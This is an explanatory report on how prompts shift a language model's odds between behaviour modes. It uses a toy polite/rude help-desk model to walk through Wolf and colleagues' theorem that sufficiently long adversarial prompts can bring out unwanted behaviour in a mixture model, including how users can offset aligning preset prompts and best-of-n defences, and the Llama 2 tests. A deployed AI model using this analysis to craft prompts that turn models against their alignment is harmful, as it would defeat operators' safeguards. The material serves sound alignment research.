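# When a prompt can and cannot change the odds between a language model's behaviours

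## What does it mean for a prompt to change the odds between behaviours?

A language model is a computer system that takes some text and gives a probability for each word that could come next. It writes by picking a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. A prompt is the text that a user supplies for the model to continue, such as "Dear customer, about your complaint:". The same model can often continue the same prompt in quite different ways, so the reply to that complaint might be courteous or insulting. Companies that deploy these models want prompts that prevent insulting replies, but some of their users look for prompts that produce them anyway.

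Whether either group can succeed depends on how the text so far affects the way the model continues it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring out any given behaviour if the model gives it a probability above zero. Readers objected that the result depends mostly on one assumption, that the model's text is a mixture of a well-behaved source and an ill-behaved one.

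### From the next word to whole texts

Take the words "So long and thanks for". In an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word. Once "all" has joined the text, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability that it continues with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, but nothing here turns on the difference.)

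The same multiplication works from the first word to the last. This is the chain rule of probability:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1)\,P(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2) \cdots P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

The bar means "given". Jurafsky and Martin calculate the probability of "I want English food" using counts from a set of restaurant queries. The factors are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68, and their product, the probability of the sentence, is about 0.00003. The last factor is for a marker at the end of the sentence, which counts as one more word. Without the marker, the probabilities would sum to one separately for each length of text, and there would be no single distribution over all texts. Their restaurant model is very simple. Each factor depends only on the previous word, whereas in a large language model it can depend on many thousands of previous words.

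So a rule for the next word is also a distribution over whole texts, and it is possible to go back the other way:

$$P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{P(\text{prompt followed by continuation})}{P(\text{prompt})}$$

A prompt narrows the texts a model could write to those that begin with the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training). It changes the odds of rudeness if rudeness is more or less common among those texts than among all the texts the model could write.

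From here on, this report uses the sentence as its unit, as Wolf and colleagues do. They note that one could use paragraphs instead, but the numerical values would differ.

### Behaviour modes

A behaviour mode is a recognisable way of continuing text, with its own probabilities over sentences. Politeness can be a mode, as can a particular persona. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) defines a persona only by its distribution over statements. This report defines modes the same way, so a mode doesn't require a character inside the model.

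The running example is a model that works at a shop's help desk and writes either politely or rudely. To keep the arithmetic exact, suppose there are only three sentences it can write.

| Sentence | Probability in polite mode | Probability in rude mode | Likelihood ratio, rude to polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Happy to help with that." | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| "The shop opens at nine." | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
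| "Work it out yourself." | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 |

A mode is different from a kind of sentence, because each mode can produce every sentence. The polite mode occasionally produces "Work it out yourself", and the rude mode produces a civil sentence half the time.

The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of text is under one mode than under the other. "Work it out yourself." is 50 times more probable under the rude mode. The sentence giving the opening hours is equally probable under both, so it provides no evidence about the mode.

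The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average logarithm of this ratio when the text comes from the first of the two distributions:

$$D_{KL}(\text{rude} \,\|\, \text{polite}) = 0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.59} + 0.40 \ln\frac{0.40}{0.40} + 0.50 \ln\frac{0.50}{0.01} \approx 1.78$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Since $e^{1.78}$ is about 6, a sentence from the rude mode typically favours the rude mode by a factor of six. This is a geometric average, and the factor varies a lot between the three sentences. The order of the two distributions matters. Sentences from the polite mode give only about 1.01 nats in favour of the polite mode, mostly because the rude mode produces pleasantries more often than the polite mode produces insults.

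The remaining number is the prior weight α, the probability of the less wanted mode before any prompt. The help-desk model is in its rude mode for 1% of sentences, so α = 0.01.

The help-desk model's 1% is an assumption, and nobody can look up the corresponding number for a real model. Wolf and colleagues argue that a decomposition into modes always exists in theory. One can label every piece of training text by its source, treat each source as a component with its own weight, and group the ill-behaved sources separately from the rest. α is the total weight of the ill-behaved group. But they also say there is no natural way to extract such components from a trained model, and they used specially tuned copies of a model as stand-ins for them in their experiments. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* likewise notes that a pretrained model has no known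 prior over personas.

There is still reason to think that current systems have something like modes. *The persona selection model*, a post by researchers at Anthropic, proposes that training on large amounts of text gives a model a distribution over personas, some helpful and others rude or manipulative. It also proposes that further training as an assistant shifts this distribution without narrowing it to a single persona, so the text of a conversation can still change it. In its summary of the post, Anthropic is confident that this is an important part of how assistants behave today, but less sure that it is a complete explanation.

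### Two ways for modes to produce a text

What a long text looks like depends on when the model picks a mode, as well as on the modes themselves and the prior weight.

In a mixture model it picks once, at the start, and the chosen mode governs the whole sequence. Think of a drawer of letters in which one letter in a hundred is by a rude clerk from the greeting to the signature. In symbols, for a text of sentences $s_1$ to $s_n$,

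$$P(s_1 \dots s_n) = \alpha\, P_{\text{rude}}(s_1 \dots s_n) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{polite}}(s_1 \dots s_n)$$

The weights multiply the probabilities of entire texts, and Wolf and colleagues are explicit that their assumption concerns whole sequences in this sense.

In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state produces each item and can change between one item and the next. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with an example from Jason Eisner, a diary that records how many ice creams its author ate each day. The reader has to work out from the counts which days were hot and which were cold. After a hot day, the next day is hot with probability 0.6. The author eats three ice creams with probability 0.4 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cold one. The model makes the simplifying assumptions that each day's weather depends only on the previous day's weather, and that each day's count depends only on that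 day's weather. In the help desk example, the hidden state is "rude" or "polite" instead of hot or cold, and the items are sentences instead of ice cream counts.

The two structures can also nest. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) built an artificial training set in which each document has one fixed hidden "concept". That concept governs a hidden Markov model, which moves from state to state within the document. Their everyday example is a short biography, in which the concept stays the same as the text moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation.

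### Odds between modes, wording within a mode

A prompt can alter what a model writes through two separate channels. Xie and colleagues write the probability of an output as a sum over concepts, and with only two modes the sum is short:

$$P(s \mid \text{prompt}) = P(\text{rude} \mid \text{prompt})\,P_{\text{rude}}(s \mid \text{prompt}) + P(\text{polite} \mid \text{prompt})\,P_{\text{polite}}(s \mid \text{prompt})$$

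In each product, the first factor is the probability that the continuation comes from that mode, and the second is the probability of the sentence given that mode. Reweighting changes the first factors, whereas changing the second factors alters the wording within a mode. For example, if a customer writes in French, both modes presumably switch to French, so the continuation changes completely, but the odds between courtesy and rudeness may stay the same.

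An example from Xie and colleagues shows both channels. They prompt GPT-3, an early large model, with "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", and the model's most probable next word is "Polish". On their account, the two examples cause reweighting by raising the probability of the concept in which a nationality follows a name. The model's predictions for Marie Curie within that concept determine whether the next word is "Polish", "French" or "German". A change in behaviour that comes from text in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

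The channels are easy to confuse in practice because one observed number can reflect either of them. Without a prompt, the help-desk model writes "Work it out yourself." with probability

$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.50 = 0.0149$$

or about 1.5% of the time. Suppose that after some prompt the figure is 5%. Perhaps the rude mode's probability has risen from 1% to about 8.2%, with both modes otherwise as they were. Or perhaps the rude mode is still at 1% and the polite mode has become curter, producing the sentence 4.5% of the time where it used to do so 1% of the time. Counting insults cannot separate these explanations.

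The other two sentences can help. Pure reweighting moves all the probabilities together along a fixed path, so "Happy to help with that." must fall from 58.5% to 55% and the opening hours must stay at 40%. Any other pattern means the wording within at least one mode has changed. This check is much harder with a real model, because nobody has the table of sentence probabilities for each mode.

### Three models with the same 1%

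The three versions of the help-desk model below have the same modes and keep the table of three sentences. In each version, a sentence depends only on the mode that produces it. The versions differ only in when the mode can change.

- **Version A** draws the mode once, with a 1% chance of rude, and keeps it for the whole text. It is a mixture model.
- **Version B** draws the mode afresh for every sentence, with a 1% chance of rude each time, whatever came before. It is a context-ignoring model: its next sentence always has the same distribution.
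- **Version C** starts in the rude mode with a 1% chance, and the mode then persists but can switch. After a polite-mode sentence it passes to rude with probability p = 0.002, and after a rude-mode sentence it passes back with probability q = 0.198. It is a hidden Markov model.

The switching rates in C are set to keep the rude share at 1%. From one sentence to the next, 0.99 × 0.002 = 0.00198 of all texts switch from polite to rude, and 0.01 × 0.198 = 0.00198 switch from rude to polite. Because these fractions are equal, the hundredth sentence is as likely to come from the rude mode as the first.

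A reader therefore cannot tell the versions apart from one unprompted sentence. By the sum above, every version produces "Work it out yourself." with probability 0.0149, and the probabilities of the other two sentences are also the same for every version. Someone could restart the model a million times, read one sentence each time, and estimate these probabilities very precisely, but still learn nothing about which version was running.

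Longer texts are another matter.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring sentences both come from the rude mode | 1% | 0.01% | 0.80% |
| Two neighbouring sentences are both "Work it out yourself." | 0.26% | 0.022% | 0.21% |
| A 100-sentence text has no sentence from the rude mode | 99% | 37% | 81% |
| Average length of a rude stretch | the whole text | 1.01 sentences | about 5 sentences |

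A concentrates its rudeness in a few texts that are rude throughout. B spreads the same amount thinly over most long texts, while C produces occasional rude passages. If a large sample of B's texts were cut into sentences, shuffled and reassembled, the new texts would be statistically the same as the old ones. Shuffling A's or C's sentences in this way would break up the runs of rudeness.

B also shows why it matters that the mixture formula applies to whole texts. Each of its sentences, taken alone, is a 99-to-1 blend of the two modes, as in A. But most of its long texts contain both polite and rude sentences, so its texts are not a blend of all-polite and all-rude ones.

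All three versions are the same machine with different switching rates. Setting p and q to zero turns C into A. Setting p = 0.01 and q = 0.99 turns it into B, because the next sentence then has a 1% chance of being rude whichever mode the current one is in. The correlation between the modes of neighbouring sentences is 1 − p − q, which equals 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.8 for C.

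## How does a prompt shift the odds when one mode governs the whole text?

In version A of the help-desk model, one draw at the start decides whether the whole text is polite or rude, and the reader never sees the result. A prompt is the beginning of such a text. If it reads more like text from the rude mode than text from the polite mode, the draw probably came out rude, in which case the rest of the text will be rude too.

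### The odds rule

Write $x$ for the prompt. A text is rude and begins with $x$ with probability $\alpha P_{\text{rude}}(x)$. It is polite and begins with $x$ with probability $(1-\alpha) P_{\text{polite}}(x)$. Every text that begins with $x$ is one or the other, so the rude share of them is

$$P(\text{rude} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha P_{\text{rude}}(x)}{\alpha P_{\text{rude}}(x) + (1-\alpha) P_{\text{polite}}(x)}$$

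The polite share has the same denominator, which cancels when one share is divided by the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{rude} \mid x)}{P(\text{polite} \mid x)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_{\text{rude}}(x)}{P_{\text{polite}}(x)}$$

The odds after the prompt equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio of the prompt. This is Bayes' rule, written for odds.

Suppose that α = 0.01, so the odds start at 1 to 99, and that each sentence of the prompt is ten times as probable under the rude mode. (The insult in the help-desk table has a ratio of 50, but ten gives rounder numbers.) In version A each sentence depends only on the mode, so the sentences' ratios multiply.

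| Rude sentences in the prompt | Likelihood ratio | Odds, rude to polite | Probability of the rude mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 to 99 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 100 | 100 to 99 | 50.3% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 99 | 91.0% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,000 to 99 | 99.0% |

The probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, although each sentence multiplies the odds by the same factor of 10. The log odds therefore rise by ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, each time.

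The logarithm is also why a small prior weight protects so little here. If α were one in a million, six such sentences would bring the rude mode to 50% and eight would bring it to 99%. When the mode is ten thousand times rarer, the person writing the prompt needs only four more sentences to reach the same probability.

A prompt's length alone does not change the odds. Repeating the sentence about opening hours a thousand times leaves the probability of the rude mode at 1%, because that sentence has a ratio of 1. The sentence "Happy to help with that." has a ratio of 0.17, so it moves the odds towards politeness.

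The formula also applies to the whole text, regardless of who wrote each part, so a customer's insults can count as evidence about how the clerk will reply. But if polite clerks are insulted as often as rude ones, both modes give the insults about the same probability, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change.

### Picking out a task from examples

The same arithmetic is one way to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, analysed a model trained on a mixture of tasks. Each training text comes from a single task, which the text doesn't name. The prompt contains several independent examples of one task, each an input with its answer, separated by a marker such as a new line. Such prompts don't resemble the training text, so it isn't obvious that a model could use them.

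Their standard of success is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A family of tasks is learnable in context if, for every positive ε and δ, enough training text and enough examples in the prompt bring the model's error within ε of the lowest error any predictor could reach, with probability at least 1 − δ. Learning is efficient if the amount of training text and the number of examples needed grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

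Wies and colleagues make four main assumptions:

- Training brings the model's next-token probabilities close to the true ones.
- Within any one task, the text after a separator is nearly independent of the text before it.
- Every token keeps some minimum probability in every context, under every task.
- Every task has some minimum prior weight.

They then compare the probability of the prompt under a wrong task with its probability under the right one. This ratio shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, because the likelihood ratios of independent examples multiply, as in the table above. It shrinks faster when the KL divergence between the right task and the closest wrong task is larger. That divergence must also be large enough to outweigh the disturbance from the artificial separators. Once the right task dominates the mixture, the model answers according to that task.

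Xie and colleagues had already shown that a model of this general kind learns in context, but only for a particular class of hidden Markov mixtures, with perfect training, and in the limit of infinitely many examples. The result from Wies and colleagues holds for any mixture that meets their assumptions, allows for imperfect training, and requires only a finite number of examples.

A prompt can still affect what the model writes next under the second assumption. In version A, sentences are fully independent given the mode, but the first sentence gives evidence about the mode and therefore about the second sentence. After one "Work it out yourself.", the rude mode has a probability of 34%, and the chance that the next sentence repeats the insult is about 17%, up from 1.5% without a prompt.

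The result of Wies and colleagues holds even if someone flips the answers in the examples at random, because the rest of each example still points to the task. They connect this with earlier experiments in which random answers barely lowered performance. On their reading, the examples mostly identify a task that the model learned in training. This limits reweighting to selecting among the modes a model already has. Wies and colleagues leave open how their results might extend to tasks absent from training.

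### A score for behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* shares three of its five authors with the earlier paper on in-context learning and applies the same analysis to unwanted behaviour. Wolf and colleagues drop the assumption of near-independence and add a score between −1 and +1 that rates every sentence on one chosen behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour expectation is the average score of its next sentence.

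Suppose the help-desk model's reply scores +1 if it is "Happy to help with that.", 0 if it gives the opening hours, and −1 if it is "Work it out yourself." The polite mode then averages +0.58 and the rude mode −0.40. Without a prompt, the model averages +0.57 because it is nearly always in the polite mode.

Wolf and colleagues call a model γ-prompt-misalignable if, for every ε above zero, some prompt brings its behaviour expectation below γ + ε. For example, with γ = −0.40 and ε = 0.01, some prompt must bring the help-desk model's expectation below −0.39, which is nearly as bad as the rude mode.

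Their main assumption, Definition 5 in the paper, has one condition for each of three Greek letters:

- **α.** The model is a mixture over whole texts, and the ill-behaved component has a prior weight α greater than zero.
- **β.** Take texts of $n$ sentences from the ill-behaved component and compare the two components' distributions for the next sentence. The KL divergence, averaged over those texts, must exceed β for every $n$, including zero.
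- **γ.** The behaviour expectation of the ill-behaved component must be at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prefix.

The condition on γ is very demanding, because it requires a rude clerk to stay rude even after a page of courtesies. Version A meets it by construction, since its modes do not depend on earlier sentences. Real text may well fail to meet it, because the ill-behaved component combines many sources, and a long courteous prefix shifts the weights towards the mildest of them, whose next sentence may be civil. So even if one can always sort training text into two piles with α above zero, the pile of bad sources need not satisfy Definition 5.

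The theorem would hold under a weaker condition than the definition's, though. Its proof uses the condition on γ only after one particular prompt, which the ill-behaved component is likely to produce. It would be enough for that component to behave badly after text like its own output.

### The theorem and its proof

Under Definition 5, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the behaviour expectation below γ + ε, and that its length in sentences need be no more than

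$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

rounded up to a whole number. The proof, given here in the terms of the help desk, rests on three lemmas.

Lemma 3 shows that a sufficiently one-sided prompt exists. The chain rule splits the logarithm of the likelihood ratio into a sum with one term per sentence. When the text comes from the rude mode, each term averages more than β, so the sum over $n$ sentences averages more than $n\beta$. At least one text must reach its own average, so there is some text $x$ of $n$ sentences for which

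$$\frac{P_{\text{polite}}(x)}{P_{\text{rude}}(x)} < e^{-n\beta}$$

Lemma 1 shows that after such a prompt the whole model nearly coincides with the rude mode. Write $w$ for the weight that the polite mode still has. For any next sentence $s$,

$$P(s \mid x) - P_{\text{rude}}(s \mid x) = w\,\bigl[P_{\text{polite}}(s \mid x) - P_{\text{rude}}(s \mid x)\bigr]$$

and the odds rule gives

$$w < \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \times \frac{P_{\text{polite}}(x)}{P_{\text{rude}}(x)}$$

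(The paper states this lemma as a bound on the ratio of the two probabilities, but the content is the same.)

Lemma 2 extends the result to scores. Every score lies between −1 and +1, and the absolute differences between two probability distributions add up to at most 2, so the model's behaviour expectation is within $2w$ of the rude mode's. $2w$ is smaller than ε if the polite-to-rude likelihood ratio is below αε/4. By Lemma 3, ln(4/αε)/β sentences are enough to bring the ratio below that threshold, which gives the length in the theorem. The rude mode's expectation is at most γ, so the model's is below γ + ε.

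In the example with a ratio of ten, β is ln 10, or 2.30 (strictly, any number just below that). With α and ε both at 0.01, the length is (4.61 + 4.61 + 1.39)/2.30 ≈ 4.6, so five sentences are enough. With the modes in the help-desk table, β is 1.78 and six sentences are enough.

These are upper bounds, so shorter prompts may exist. In the help-desk model, three insults in a row bring the expectation below −0.39. The bound is higher because it is based on the rude mode's average sentence, and sentences in that mode are often civil.

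An existence proof also doesn't say how common such prompts are. Wolf and colleagues cover this in a separate theorem, which adds a limit σ² on how much the log likelihood ratio varies, per sentence. A random text from the ill-behaved component then has the promised effect with probability 1 − δ, provided that its length exceeds both

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{4\sigma^2}{\beta^2\delta}$$

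For the help-desk model and a 90% guarantee, the second number is larger, at 61 sentences. Counting the possible texts directly gives 11 sentences. The theorem is this loose because it uses only the mean and variance of the evidence.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which makes a behaviour rare without removing it is not safe against adversarial prompts. But they note that a smaller α requires a longer prompt, so a limit on prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail. By the odds rule, holding the rude mode at 1% against twenty sentences with a ratio of ten each would require a prior weight α of about $10^{-22}$.

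All this depends on the model being a mixture of whole texts. Version B is not such a mixture, and no prompt affects it. The guarantee also covers only the first sentence after the prompt. Wolf and colleagues point out that a claim about long outputs would need a score for the whole output.

### Preset prompts, conversations and repeated sampling

Companies that deploy models have their own defences, and Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to three situations. Each one increases the prompt length that guarantees the unwanted behaviour.

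| Situation | Sentences added |
|---|---|
| A preset aligning prompt of $m$ sentences | $\frac{\beta'}{\beta}m + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{m}{\delta}} + 1$ |
| A conversation with $n$ replies, the $i$-th of length $a_i$ | $\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\beta'}{\beta}a_i + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{n a_i}{\delta}}\right) + n$ |
| The best of $n$ sampled replies | $\frac{\ln n}{\beta}$ |

Here β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence that a sentence of well-behaved text gives for the well-behaved component, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

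A preset prompt is text that the operator places before anything the user writes. A polite preset lowers the odds of the rude mode, so the user has to write more rude text to offset it. In the help-desk model, a sentence from the polite mode shifts the log odds towards that mode by 1.01 nats on average, and a sentence from the rude mode shifts them the other way by 1.78, so it takes about 5.7 rude sentences to cancel a preset of ten polite ones. The square-root term allows for a preset that happens to be more one-sided than average. The formula also counts one final, badly behaved sentence, which the proof uses to bring out the difference between the components.

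This theorem needs stronger assumptions. The components must remain distinguishable after any prefix that ends in a badly behaved sentence, and every badly behaved sentence must be more probable under the ill-behaved component. The theorem also treats the preset as a random sample of well-behaved text, but an operator would presumably choose a better one. Ten copies of "Happy to help with that." give 17.7 nats of evidence for the polite mode, compared with 10.1 for ten average sentences from that mode. But the user can also choose what to write, and five insults would outweigh the ten pleasantries. Under the odds rule, even a very good preset of fixed length gives only a fixed amount of protection.

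In a conversation, the model's replies become part of the text. Early replies probably come from the polite mode, so they count as evidence for it. If the model refuses an offensive request, the refusal makes later refusals more likely. The user therefore has to write enough to offset the replies, plus one badly behaved sentence per turn. The extra text required by α and ε does not grow with the number of turns, so the user can spread it over many short messages.

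In best-of-$n$ sampling, the operator generates $n$ replies and a scoring function picks the best one. In the proof, the function picks a bad reply only if all $n$ come from the ill-behaved component. The polite mode's remaining weight must then be about $n$ times smaller than before, which takes ln($n$)/β extra sentences. If each sentence shifts the odds by a factor of ten, choosing among 100 replies adds only two sentences.

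That calculation needs an assumption missing from the theorem. When all $n$ replies come from the ill-behaved component, Wolf and colleagues treat the chosen reply as an ordinary sample from that component, although the scoring function has picked the best of them. The difference matters if the component sometimes produces good sentences. The rude mode at the help desk, for example, writes "Happy to help with that." 10% of the time. Even if the rude mode had taken over completely, 100 replies would almost always include that sentence, and the scoring function would choose it. Definition 5 allows such a mode because it restricts only the average score. So the small ln($n$)/β term holds for uniformly bad modes, but repeated sampling with a reliable scorer can do much better against a mode that is bad only on average.

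### If the evidence thins out

The condition on β requires the rude mode's sentences to remain informative, on average, however long the text already is. Real text may not meet this condition. After a page of insults, even a model of polite writing might predict more insults, perhaps because the page looks like a quotation, and then the next insult is only weak evidence about which mode is at work.

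Wolf and colleagues show in an appendix that the result still holds under a weaker assumption, that the divergence after $n$ sentences exceeds $\beta/n^{\eta}$ for some $\eta$ from 0 up to but not including 1. The evidence per sentence may then fall toward zero, but the total still grows without limit, roughly as $\beta n^{1-\eta}$, so some prompt still works, though it has to be longer. For example, if the $k$-th sentence gives $2.30/\sqrt{k}$ nats instead of 2.30, the earlier example needs nine sentences instead of five.

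A faster decline can limit how far a prompt shifts the odds, however long the prompt is. Suppose that the first rude sentence multiplies the odds by 10 and that each later one adds half as many nats as the sentence before it. The total can never exceed 4.6 nats, a factor of 100. Starting from 1 to 99, the odds approach 100 to 99, so no prompt of this kind takes the rude mode's probability much past 50%. A smaller prior weight α would lower this ceiling, and extra length could not make up for it.

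### The test on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a post-trained model that Meta released in 2023. The model is small by current standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The researchers took statements that others had sorted by behaviour, such as agreeableness or hostility to immigration, and fine-tuned a copy of the chat model on the unwanted ones. They used this copy as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component and the original chat model as the well-behaved one.

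They first measured how distinguishable the two were, using the KL divergence between their replies. For agreeableness, the divergence stayed above about 20 nats as the prompt grew, so they took β ≈ 20, a factor of nearly 500 million per sentence. For anti-immigration statements, the figure in nats was about half as large. "Sentence" is a loose term here, because they calculated the divergence over eight-token replies.

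They then examined whether the chat model converges on the badly behaved copy when both continue text written by the copy. For a true mixture, the theory limits the divergence between the ill-behaved component and the whole model after a prompt of $n$ sentences:

$$D_{KL} < \ln\left(1 + e^{\ln(1/\alpha) - \beta n}\right)$$

This bound starts at ln(1/α), falls almost in a straight line with slope β, and flattens out near zero after ln(1/α)/β sentences. The measured divergence also fell towards zero, and a line through its early part put the turning point at about three sentences.

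The replies changed at roughly the same point. The researchers sampled 32 replies after each sentence of ten prompts and classified each reply by hand from its first sentence. The chat model gave only well-behaved replies after one sentence of prompt and shifted after about three. With an aligning prompt in front, it shifted about one sentence later, which fits the theorem on presets.

The convergence was incomplete in that the replies still split into two kinds, some showing the unwanted behaviour and others trying to avoid it. A mixture predicts such a split while both modes have substantial weight. But the fitted slopes for the chat model were roughly 5 to 10 nats per sentence, and at that rate a mode's weight should go from 1% to 99% in less than two sentences. Differences between the ten prompts could blur the change somewhat, or the model may not be a two-component mixture.

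The base model, Llama 2 13B without the post-training, was easier to turn and gave unwanted replies after a single sentence. Its fitted β was only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's fitted slope (not of the 20 from the first measurement). Wolf and colleagues suggest that post-training may make unwanted behaviour both rarer and more distinguishable. These effects work against each other, because the prompt length needed depends on ln(1/α)/β. If both ln(1/α) and β grew fivefold, the model would behave far better without a prompt but be just as easy to turn with one. This is a conjecture with thin evidence. They also formatted the prompts differently for the two models, which could account for part of the difference.

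A more basic problem is that a fine-tuned copy isn't a component of the model it came from. The researchers trained the copy to behave differently from the original, so a large divergence between the two is expected and need not equal the divergence between any modes inside the chat model. Their estimates of the prior weight α have the same weakness. They put ln(1/α) between 18 and 30, which makes α somewhere between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. They took these numbers from the divergence before any prompt, which equals ln(1/α) only if the copy is a true component and never writes anything that the other component would write.

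Any model that tends to continue in the style of its context would come to resemble the copy after reading enough of the copy's text, even a model whose modes can switch partway through. So convergence doesn't show that a model is a mixture either.

Wolf and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence, from inside the Llama models. A simple classifier could separate wanted from unwanted statements using the models' internal representations, with an average accuracy of about 95% over 100 behaviours. The representations therefore encode the difference, which is necessary for reweighting, but this doesn't establish that a single hidden choice governs a whole text.

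The experiments also used the chat model in two different roles. In the measurement of β, it stood for the well-behaved component, and it stayed well-behaved however much of the copy's text it was given. In the test of convergence, it stood for the whole mixture, and it began to misbehave after a few sentences. The statements were of the same kind both times, but the researchers separated them differently, and they chose the first format because the chat model kept behaving well with it. A defender of the mixture account could say that unwanted text has a much smaller prior weight in the first format. In that case, α and β depend on the layout of the text as well as on the behaviour being studied, such as disagreeableness.

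## When does a prompt leave the odds unchanged?

In their original abstract, Wolf and colleagues claimed more than their theorem proves, because they left out the mixture assumption. Without that assumption, it is not true that every behaviour a model might show can be brought out by some prompt. One early reader tried to refute the theorem itself with a counterexample.

Every sentence the reader's model writes is A, B or C. It writes A with probability 0.8, whatever came before. Otherwise it writes C at the start of a text and B everywhere else. C is the bad behaviour and scores −1, while A and B score +1. The reader split this model into a component that always writes A, with weight 0.8, and a component that opens with C and then writes only B, with weight 0.2. The two components never write the same sentence, so they are perfectly distinguishable, and the second scores −1 at the start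 of a text. The theorem therefore seemed to guarantee a prompt that would bring the whole model's score close to −1, but no such prompt exists, because C can only open a text and does so with probability 0.2.

The reader withdrew the example when someone pointed out a misreading. The paper required the supremum of the ill-behaved component's score over all prompts, meaning the best behaviour any prompt can get from it, to be at most γ. The component must therefore behave badly after every prompt. The reader had taken the supremum for an infimum, the worst behaviour any prompt can get, so that a single bad prompt would have been enough. In the example, the ill-behaved component writes B, which scores +1, after any text that begins with C. It therefore fails the condition, and the theorem does not apply to this model.

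The split has another flaw, at least under the current paper's definition, which concerns whole texts. If the model were a mixture of the two components, a text that opened with A would continue with A for ever, but the model follows A with B one time in five. So the weights 0.8 and 0.2 give the right probabilities for each sentence on its own, but not for the whole text.

Another participant in the discussion proposed a simpler model with the same feature, which is version B of the help desk. It ignores its prompt and draws each sentence independently, from a bad distribution with probability α and from a good one otherwise. Bad sentences are always possible and can differ from good ones by any amount, but no prompt, however long, makes them more likely. The participant concluded that the argument depends mostly on the mixture assumption.

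That exchange was about an earlier version of the paper, and Wolf and colleagues have since changed the definition. In the published abstract, they also restrict the claim to "within the limits of this framework". In their slides for a talk on the paper, however, they conclude more broadly that a language model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt". Version B is a counterexample, because it has frozen weights and no prompt can misalign it.

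### How much weight an always-rude component could have

Version B produces rude sentences 1% of the time, so it may seem natural to describe it as 1% rude model and 99% polite model. To see why this fails, suppose that an always-rude component has weight $a$ in the model:

$$P(x) = a\,P_{\text{rude}}(x) + (1-a)\,P_{\text{rest}}(x)$$

The last term cannot be negative, so for every text $x$,

$$a \le \frac{P(x)}{P_{\text{rude}}(x)}$$

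In the simplest case, the polite and rude modes have no sentences in common. The model draws $n$ rude sentences in a row with probability $\alpha^n$. The always-rude component always produces $n$ rude sentences in a row, so its weight can be at most $\alpha^n$, which is $10^{-20}$ for ten sentences and $\alpha = 0.01$.

The help desk's two modes share some sentences, which raises the limit a little. Ten copies of "Work it out yourself." have probability $0.0149^{10}$ in version B and $0.5^{10}$ in the rude mode, so the rude mode's weight can be at most $0.0298^{10}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-16}$. The limit is 3% for one copy and below 0.1% for two, and with enough copies it falls below any positive number. Definition 5 requires one positive weight that works for texts of every length, so no weight satisfies it.

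Choosing a different ill-behaved component for Version B does not help, because no component's average politeness score can stay below a negative γ as the text grows. The inequality holds for any component, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between a component and the whole model is never more than ln(1/$a$). For a component with a weight of 1%, this limit is 4.6 nats for the entire text. By the chain rule, the total difference between the component and the model is the sum of their differences at each sentence, so the average difference per sentence shrinks to zero as the text grows. Version B's sentences average +0.57 on the politeness score, so the component's average must approach +0.57 too.

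### Independence

What matters in version B is that the continuation is statistically independent of the prompt. In symbols, for every prompt $x$ and every continuation $c$,

$$P(x \text{ followed by } c) = P(x)\,P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of the continuation averaged over all prompts of the same length. Dividing by $P(x)$ gives $P(c \mid x) = P(c)$, so every prompt leads to the same distribution of continuations. The step also works in reverse. The choice of prompt has no effect exactly when this equation holds.

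The condition concerns which prompt someone writes, not whether they write one. In the withdrawn counterexample, any prompt prevents C, because C can only occur at the start of a text. But every prompt is followed by A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, so rewording the prompt doesn't change the odds.

A weaker condition is enough to keep the odds between modes the same. The prompt must be independent of the mode that produces the continuation, but it can still affect the wording, as with the customer who writes in French.

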